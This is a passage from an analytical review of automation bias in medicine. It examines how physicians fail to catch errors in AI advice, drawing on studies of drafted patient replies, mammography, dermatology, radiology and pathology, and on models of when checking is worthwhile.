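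For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four edited the message and left the error in. They may have been improving the tone or shortening the text. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these physicians had checked the draft carefully.

The errors also required different kinds of checking. A physician can catch a misspelled medicine by reading the draft closely. To catch the missed ketoacidosis, the physician has to reread the parent's message, consider what the symptoms could mean, and notice that the draft never mentions the most dangerous possibility. Only five of the 20 flagged this omission, which came in a reply that would have been sensible for a child with a stomach virus.

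Biro's study had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. Some of the physicians might have given outdated vaccine advice without a draft, though they couldn't have passed on a draft's misspelling. The physicians' opinions of the tool were a poor guide to its safety. After the exercise, 90% said they trusted its performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one message containing an error.

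In real clinics, physicians usually ignore the draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low uptake in live pilots, with nearly all drafts needing edits. Low uptake limits how many errors reach patients, but clinicians presumably keep the drafts that look good, as the stomach-bug reply would have.

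### Do physicians learn from outcomes?

Experience might correct physicians' misplaced trust in AI, because they could notice that patients who follow bad advice tend to do badly. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The AI was a simple classifier that gave each patient one of two labels, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

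Each physician treated 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. The AI labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

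In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0. The recovery rates in the table follow from these probabilities and the share of patients treated.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Expected recovery, all patients | Mean rating of the drug | Correct rating |
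|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: high sensitivity | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First: low sensitivity | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second: high sensitivity | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second: low sensitivity | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labelled as highly sensitive, and judged it more effective for them. In the first experiment, these patients recovered more often, but only because physicians had treated more of them. A physician who compared the overall recovery rates of the two groups would have concluded that the AI was right. Comparing only treated patients would have revealed the error, because they recovered at the same rate in both groups.

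That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where both types recovered equally often with or without treatment. But physicians would have seen about 16 treated patients recover under one label and about eight under the other, and they seem to have counted these successes without considering how many patients got better untreated. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the low-sensitivity patients also tended to rate it as more effective for those patients. This correlation fits the account but can't prove it.

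Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classifier may make sense when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient. Each physician also had noisy evidence. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients of one type and 17 of the other, and recovery rates in groups that small typically differ by around 11 points through chance alone. No individual therefore had overwhelming grounds for discarding the labels. But chance can't explain the average result, because it would have favoured the low-sensitivity patients as often as the others, and it doesn't justify rating a useless drug at 47 or 68 out of 100.

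Participants in the first experiment rated the classifier's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, even though they had seen the outcomes of 60 patients and those outcomes did not support its labels. Those who rated it lower were not measurably less influenced by it. The experiments tested people who reported being physicians on a survey platform, and gave them none of the history or test results that physicians normally use. But the task was easier than practice in one respect, because participants answered the same question each time and learned every patient's outcome immediately. A physician who takes a language model's advice may learn the outcome weeks later, if at all, and the next patient will probably have a different problem.

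### What training in AI does and does not prevent

Qazi's trial shows that a language model's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because every physician in the trial had received it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or far more. The team's earlier trial can't measure the effect of training either, because all of its physicians had taken the course. The large gain in that trial came from access to GPT-4o.

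In that earlier trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so training had not taught them to take full advantage of good advice. But the physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which gives some idea of what they can contribute. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told his university, LUMS in Lahore, that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

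A course can teach physicians that models invent facts and leave things out, and it can teach habits such as forming their own list of diagnoses first. It may still leave many errors uncaught, because physicians need some sign that the answer about a particular patient is wrong, and that sign usually has to come from medical knowledge or the record. General warnings may only make them more reluctant to accept any advice. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, adds that review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. Training may improve competence, but it can't guarantee that a busy physician will reread the patient's message before replying.

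Qazi's team has since tested showing physicians how accurate each recommendation is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

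So physicians still had room to improve after training, and case-by-case information probably helped them do so. The published result is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so we can't tell whether the physicians rejected more errors or accepted more good advice. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the mistake, and will be green if they make the same one.

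## Does more expertise protect against wrong advice?

Years in practice, skill at the particular task, and familiarity with AI could each help someone catch wrong AI advice, but they don't always come together. A hospital that asks its most senior staff to check the advice is usually selecting for years in practice. A family doctor with 25 years in practice may have seen a rare skin cancer only once or twice. A trainee who uses ChatGPT every day may know its typical mistakes but little about skin.

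### Years in practice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, while software suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

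| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They rated about five or six of the 12 images correctly, and the inexperienced readers two or three. Long experience therefore seems to have helped, though even these readers got more than half of the images wrong. Moderate experience helped very little. The inexperienced readers were also more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that an image was more suspicious than it really was.

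When the suggestions were right, all three groups scored about 80%, so those scores don't show whether the groups differed in skill. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, which makes the differences in the last column hard to interpret. For example, the very experienced readers might have rated 75% of the 12 images correctly on their own, and the inexperienced readers 50%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's score by about 30 points. The very experienced readers would have been just as easy to sway, and would have scored higher only because they knew more to begin with.

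The AI in this experiment was simulated. The researchers chose the suggestions, and the software displayed them with a heat map as though it had analysed the image. If the planted errors were on easier images than those a real system would get wrong, the experiment may have overstated how much experience protects against wrong advice.

The high share of errors could also have inflated the senior readers' advantage. Nearly one suggestion in three was wrong, and senior readers were probably the most likely to notice the first few mistakes and become suspicious. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a way to generate hypotheses, not to demonstrate effects. That seems right for the size of the advantage, which is based on five people.

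The 2026 eye-tracking study of mammography comes closest to a newer test, because it used a commercial AI system and screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. With the AI, these readers found far fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than they did when reading without it. The study didn't compare junior and senior readers, but it makes it hard to believe that long experience is enough protection.

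### Lay people, students and physicians

A much larger experiment appears more encouraging. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall" against wrong advice.

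Each lay person saw 12 images of moles and had to say whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was wrong on two of the 12. The physicians and students had a far harder task. They saw 12 images of rashes and other skin conditions, with no patient history, and gave up to three diagnoses for each, in order of likelihood. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 of the 12.

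Xu's team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence in it. Each of the other groups also saw either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for reasons.

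They also varied when the groups saw the AI's advice. Half of the groups answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy participants gained or lost with the AI. For physicians, it counts only the diagnosis they put first.

| What participants saw | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
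|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Lay people's accuracy rose overall, from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was usually right. When it was wrong, they did worse with every kind of explanation, and worst with the written one. The differences between explanations on wrong advice alone could be due to chance, but written explanations clearly widened the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice. In one case, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation noted that the mole's two halves didn't match. This was a reasonable observation, but someone with no medical training couldn't know that harmless moles can look like that too.

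Wrong advice changed physicians' accuracy by at most about two points, whichever explanation they saw. Physicians who saw written explanations gained the least from the AI overall, though the differences between explanations could be due to chance. Their confidence did match their accuracy better than it had without AI.

Seeing the AI's advice first made no measurable difference to final accuracy in either group. But Xu and colleagues conclude that it makes people more deferential, even physicians, and especially when the advice comes with a written explanation. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Adjusting for other differences between participants reduced this gap to 12 points, with an uncertainty range from 4 points lower to 29 points higher, so the result is compatible with a large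 effect or none.

### How resilient were the physicians?

MIT's news office summarised the result as "clinicians caught AI errors" (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). In the same article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion in the first place.

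But working alone, these physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and had it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their first-choice accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started from about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. They also had only two options, so anyone who accepted wrong advice was sure to be wrong.

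The physicians' result rests on few diagnoses, by a rough estimate. Only some physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. If half of the 153 did, they made about 190 unaided diagnoses on images where the AI was wrong. If they were as accurate on those images as on the others, about 22 of these diagnoses were correct. Wrong advice could therefore have overturned only five or six correct diagnoses for each of the four kinds of explanation.

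Accuracy also can't show whether physicians adopted the AI's mistakes. Suppose the correct diagnosis is pityriasis rosea, but a physician first diagnoses psoriasis and then switches to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it. The physician has accepted wrong advice, but their accuracy hasn't changed because both diagnoses were wrong. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so most acceptance of wrong advice would have left accuracy unchanged. The catch rate would reveal these cases, but Xu and colleagues report accuracy and a measure of deference instead.

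Physicians also adopted right advice less readily than one might expect. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Assuming wrong advice didn't change their accuracy, they put the right diagnosis first on just under 40% of the images where the AI was right, and listed it on about 70%. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own. A physician who does that with all advice will appear to resist wrong advice without having noticed any error.

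The measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if their final answer was wrong on every image where the AI was wrong. That includes someone who copies every suggestion, but also someone who rejects every wrong suggestion and then gives a different wrong diagnosis. At 11.5% accuracy, about three-quarters of physicians would be called deferential even if they ignored the AI completely.

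The comparison with medical students is fairer because both groups did the same task. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13 points. It was also about 7 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease. Both results are consistent with expertise protecting people, but they would also appear if physicians and the more knowledgeable participants got a few more diagnoses right and gave the AI as much weight as the others did.

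The detailed results don't support Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Deference was 16 percentage points less common among participants with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with one to three. But it was only 4 points less common among those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points less common among those with more than 20, and both of these differences could easily be chance. Scores on a short test of reasoning puzzles predicted deference more consistently. Each extra point on the test was associated with about 4 percentage points less deference across students and physicians, and about 7 among physicians alone.

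The experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice misleads lay people, and some evidence that physicians defer less than students do. It gives very little evidence about whether physicians can keep a correct diagnosis when an AI contradicts it, because they rarely made one.

### A study where experience predicted little

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by studying specialists at their own work. In the study, 140 radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without a real AI system, and estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as fluid in the lungs. A radiologist's error was the difference between their estimate and the reference standard, so an estimate of 60% against a reference of 90% was an error of 30 points. The effect of the AI on each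 radiologist was how much it reduced their average error.

The AI's effect varied a good deal among radiologists, from a 1.4-point drop in average error to a 1.3-point rise. These numbers look small because they average over all 15 findings, many of them rare. On the basic question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the benefit, alone or together. When all three were combined in one model, error fell by an average of 0.07 points among the radiologists predicted to gain more and 0.09 points among those predicted to gain less. A perfect predictor would have separated radiologists whose error fell by about 0.5 points from others whose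 error rose by about 0.4.

Skill without AI was hardly more useful as a predictor. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the effect of the AI on another, they found no relationship distinguishable from chance. Radiologists with larger unaided errors had improved more with the AI when both were measured on the same cases, but this was mostly regression to the mean. People who do unusually badly on a set of cases through bad luck tend to do better on a second attempt, with or without AI.

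Inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists' judgements worse across all findings combined and on half of the individual findings examined.

A similar statistical problem affects one of Xu's results. The most deferential participants were the least accurate without AI, by about 7 points among lay people and 19 among physicians. But the researchers used the same 12 images to measure unaided accuracy and to decide who was deferential. If a person gets one image right where the AI was wrong, their unaided score rises by 8 points, and if they keep that answer, they no longer count as deferential. Part of the link between deference and low accuracy therefore comes from how the study defined deference.

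*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, seems to contradict Yu's study. It compared readers by experience across 13 studies, and in several of them less experienced readers gained more from AI. In one study with 18 readers, those with under five years of experience found lung nodules about as well with AI as those with ten years or more. But many of the experience groups in the review had only one reader, whose individual talent could explain the result. A large gain from AI also mostly reflects how much right advice helps a reader, so a beginner can gain a great deal on average and still follow nearly every mistake the AI makes.

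The same point limits what Yu's study can show about protection, because its main measure combines the benefit of good predictions with the harm of bad ones. A skilled radiologist has less to gain from a good prediction and more correct answers that a bad one could overturn, but may also be better at telling them apart. These effects could cancel out, so skill could make a large difference when the AI was wrong and still show no relationship with the AI's overall effect.

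Researchers could test this by measuring each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of X-rays, then recording their answers on another set before and after they receive right or wrong advice. They could then check whether the more accurate radiologists kept a larger share of their initially right answers when the advice was wrong.

### Why skill at the task should matter most

There is a simple reason to expect task skill to matter more than seniority or familiarity with AI. Someone who keeps a right answer in the face of wrong advice must first have had the right answer. If *a* is an expert's unaided accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong, and *s* is their relative self-reliance, then

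$$\text{accuracy with wrong advice} = a\,s + (1-a)\,g$$

where *g* is the chance that an expert who was first wrong ends up right despite the wrong advice. If *g* is close to zero, the expert's accuracy cannot rise above *a*, however independent-minded they are. Two invented reviewers show what this means in practice:

| Reviewer | Right alone | Share of right answers kept | Right with wrong advice | Points lost |
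|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8 |
| Specialist | 80% | 75% | 60% | 20 |

Measuring resilience by the loss in accuracy favors the beginner, who loses 8 points while the specialist loses 20. But the beginner loses less only because they had few right answers to lose, and they abandon most of those. The specialist keeps most of their right answers and is right 30 times as often as the beginner when the AI is wrong.

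Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays found a similar pattern among real physicians. Radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice than the other physicians did, but both groups were less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, by about the same amount.

The ceiling is not quite absolute, because wrong advice can occasionally prompt a second look that leads to the right answer. In the eye-tracking study, readers correctly cleared more healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked something on the image. An expert can also reject a suggestion without knowing the right answer, as when a physician is sure that a rash isn't Lyme disease but doesn't know what it is. Rejecting the suggestion is useful if the physician then refers the patient to a dermatologist, but much less so if they replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

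Years in practice should help to the extent that they build this skill. A breast radiologist reads thousands of mammograms and learns how many of them turned out, while a family doctor may practice just as long without finding out whether their guesses about unusual rashes were correct. This could explain why experience made a difference in Dratsch's experiment, where radiologists worked in their own specialty, but had no consistent relationship with deference in Xu's. It explains Yu's result less well, since those radiologists were also doing familiar work, but Yu's team didn't measure protection from wrong advice separately.

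Familiarity with AI probably helps most when it is specific. A radiologist who knows that a certain system often mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs knows to look again when it reports one. General experience with AI tools doesn't provide that cue, and it didn't predict the effect of AI in Yu's study. In Qazi's trial, wrong advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of AI training. Relying on AI for a long time might even erode the skills a reviewer needs to check it.

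An expert's average skill may also overstate how well they catch wrong advice, which depends on how they do on the cases the AI gets wrong. Those cases often mislead physicians too, as in the Spanish experiment with simulated consultations. But people and AI don't always fail on the same cases. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and worse when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. A hospital choosing reviewers could therefore learn more from testing them, without AI, on cases its system has got wrong than from counting their years in practice.

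## What do time pressure, workload and rare errors do to checking?

A reviewer who does well on such a test may still miss errors in a clinic, where there is less time, more other work, and much more correct advice between the mistakes. These conditions can affect checking in different ways. A physician with ten seconds for an image may be unable to check it properly. One with a full waiting room can check any single answer, but only by taking time from other patients. One whose software is nearly always right may have plenty of time to check but see little reason to.

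Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, state as fact that high workload, task complexity and time constraints make automation bias more likely. The review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports only that several researchers have raised concerns about over-reliance under pressure. Direct evidence of this effect from clinicians is limited.

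### Little time per case

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If they overestimate it, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The participants worked alone first and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

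The researchers counted how often a pathologist's estimate started on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, and ended on the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. These are shares of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors the pathologists caught.

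Time pressure may have made the mistakes bigger. When the AI misled participants, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely. By a rough calculation, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The matching counts are also too imprecise to rule out a true rise from 7% to about 11%, or a fall of similar size.

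The evidence is better on how much weight the pathologists gave the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same experiment by treating each final estimate as a blend of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, and a second measure of reliance rose by a similar amount, more than chance would readily explain. The shift is small in practice. If a pathologist's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 60%, the extra weight would move the final estimate by about 3 percentage points.

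Pathologists may be right to give the AI somewhat more weight when time is short, because a countdown makes their own estimates worse and leaves the AI's unchanged. Working alone, the participants were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. However, giving the AI more weight does more damage on the images it gets wrong.

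*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports similar results among 129 lay people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 14.8% of trials after ten seconds and in 17.7% after two. Part of this increase occurs because people who have seen less make more mistakes at first and so disagree more often with an accurate system, not because they defer to it more.

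When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% after a two-second look at a photograph, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the smaller drop after ten seconds could be due to chance rather than reduced time pressure. The photographs disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants could not check it by looking again. Being sure of their own first answer seemed to protect them. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, and 7% if they had called it definite.

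Time pressure can keep experts from forming a sound opinion of their own before any advice arrives. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents answering questions in obstetrics and gynaecology without AI got 73.2% right with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. The timed questions were probably harder, since language models also did worse on them, and adjusting for this raises the second figure to 56.5%. If the residents kept 70% of their right answers when given wrong advice, with or without a time limit, their accuracy would fall from about 51% to 40% under the limit, even though they were no more deferential. A hospital that saw this drop might wrongly blame automation bias rather than the lack of time to think.

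A countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, so pathologists can decide where to save time.

### Many cases and competing tasks

In automation research, complacency means poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They argue that automation bias depends on attention in much the same way, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

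Hospital physicians often have to divide their attention. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites reports of radiologists being interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes. If the research on complacency applies to hospitals, physicians working in these conditions should catch fewer of a system's errors than physicians working on a single task.

Lyell and colleagues varied case complexity and interruptions in their prescribing experiment with medical students. Simple cases had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information to consider, and complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. In a third set, the cases were simple, but the software interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

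| Type of case | Dangerous drug missed, no alerts | Dangerous drug missed, wrong software | Safe drug left out after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 64% |

Neither complex cases nor interruptions made the students measurably more likely to follow the software when it was wrong. But the extra load may have been too light to matter, and it was unlike the load of an afternoon in an emergency department. Complex cases were hardly more difficult than simple ones even without alerts, students were interrupted at most once per case, and nobody was waiting for them to finish.

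The students in the top row of the table had a simple case, no interruptions and a drug reference one click away, yet they still missed 79% of the dangerous drugs that the software failed to flag. Automation bias therefore doesn't require a heavy workload, and a hospital's reviewers could still miss most of a system's errors even with lighter workloads.

There is better evidence that busy physicians make more mistakes in general. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading rate make 25% more omission errors, so those who had missed 20% of abnormalities would now miss 25%. No AI was involved, so the estimate doesn't show whether hurried radiologists also defer to AI more. The common claim that time pressure increases deference rests mainly on theory and on laboratory work with lay people. Rosbach and colleagues note that the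 laboratory results conflict, with some experiments finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others finding less.

### Errors that seldom occur

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this low-prevalence effect in visual search in 2005. It may be because people who almost never find anything stop looking sooner, and also want stronger evidence before reporting a find. The same effect could lead physicians reviewing AI advice to miss more of its mistakes when mistakes are rare.

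Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, provide a rough test in radiology. Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The radiologists didn't know the proportion of cancers. The researchers compared their recall decisions with those other radiologists had made years earlier, when they read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

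| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study list, half with cancer | 81% | 33% |
| Same list, with AI | 75% | 14% |

The study readers found many more of the cancers because they recalled far more women, both with and without cancer. The index of discernment from the first section, *d′*, was about 2.4 for the original readers and 1.3 for the study readers. So the study readers were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue and much readier to suspect it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually sensed how common cancer was on the list and lowered their threshold without meaning to. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and using it partly reversed this shift. With the AI, the readers found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, and missed 39 that they had found without it.

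The readings differed in more than prevalence. The study readers were different people, they had no earlier images or patient histories, and no woman's care depended on their answers. The missing information probably explains some of the lower discernment, and the lack of consequences may explain some of the extra recalls.

If the same thing happens with wrong advice, frequent errors should make reviewers reject more advice of all kinds, so that they catch a larger share of the errors but also override more correct advice. In most of the planted-error studies described so far, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, and few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate. The same physicians would therefore probably catch a smaller share of the errors from a system that errs once in a hundred cases.

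How much a high error rate raises catch rates depends on whether participants notice it. Most of them never learned which advice had been wrong, so they could become suspicious only by catching errors themselves. Lyell's students, who missed most of the errors, may have finished the experiment still believing that the software was "highly accurate". If so, the high error rate did little to put them on guard. Participants also had less reason to be careful than they would with real patients, which lowers catch rates. Separating these effects would take an experiment that planted the same errors at two different frequencies. Such an experiment needs many cases when errors are rare, because a physician has to judge 1,000 cases to meet 20 errors at a rate of 2%, but only 50 cases at a rate of 40%. Hua's study used a realistically accurate system and so had only two errors per condition.

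### When is a check worth making?

A reviewer may also check less for a perfectly sensible reason, which is that checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. Let *q* be the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, *s* the chance that a check finds an error that is there, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking an answer pays when

$$q \, s \, L > c$$

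Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each undetected error takes 60 minutes to fix later. Checking saves time overall if the assistant is wrong in more than about 4.2% of cases. The table shows what happens when a reviewer applies this rule to 1,000 answers from assistants of increasing accuracy.

| Assistant's error rate | Expected saving per check | Does the reviewer check? | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Total cost in minutes |
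|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 80% | 20 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | Yes | 80% | 10 | 2,600 |
| 4% | 1.9 minutes | No | 0% | 40 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 1.0 minute | No | 0% | 20 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.5 minutes | No | 0% | 10 | 600 |

When the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to zero, and four times as many errors get through. The reviewer has still made the right decision by this accounting, because the total cost falls. The assistant's error rate has to fall to 1% before as few errors get through as at 5%.

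The rule also shows how time pressure and workload could reduce checking. A full waiting room makes each minute more valuable without changing the assistant's error rate. If each minute becomes twice as valuable, the break-even error rate doubles to 8.3%, and the reviewer stops checking an assistant that is wrong in 5% of cases.

Real reviewers can also check a little or a lot. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If it takes *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there, then after *V* minutes the chance that an answer contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is *q* times *e* to the power −*V*/*κ*. Finding an error saves the loss *L* minus the time *R* needed to fix it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until this chance has fallen to

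$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{L - R}$$

The assistant's error rate doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a sensible reviewer checks any answer until the remaining risk falls to the same level. With a better assistant, the risk starts closer to that level. In Lijo's example *κ* is 5 minutes, *L* is 600 and *R* is 10, so the level is 0.85%. With an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each answer and catches 92% of the errors. At 2% they spend about 4 minutes and catch 58%, and at 1% they spend less than a minute and catch 15%. In each case, between eight and nine wrong answers per thousand get through. A better assistant therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach the user until its own error rate falls below that level, when the reviewer no longer needs to check.

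Radiologists seem to adjust their effort in roughly this way. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work, with the AI's results visible in some months and hidden in others. When the AI found nothing, they took 10.8 seconds per image if they could see its result and 13.1 seconds if they couldn't. When it found something abnormal, seeing the result made no difference to their speed. The study timed the readings, so it doesn't show whether the 2.3 seconds saved were wasted effort or time in which a radiologist would have spotted something the AI had missed.

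The model assumes that reviewers know the assistant's error rate, but they have to guess it from experience. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time will give fifty right answers in a row about once in 13 attempts, and such a run feels like proof of reliability. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief about the error rate, using an AI model as the reviewer. It checked financial briefs, of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The instructions gave the cost of every check and every missed error, so the result is weak evidence about people, who rarely have such numbers.

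There are two further reasons not to treat a physician's low catch rate as a sensible way to save time. First, a check takes the physician's time immediately, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error. If a missed error really does 600 minutes' worth of harm instead of 60, checking is worthwhile at error rates down to about 0.4%, and a reviewer who stops checking at 4% saves time by leaving the patient at risk. Second, some errors do much more harm than others. The average harm may justify skipping the check on a routine refill, but it is a poor guide to whether to check advice about a vomiting child who might have ketoacidosis.

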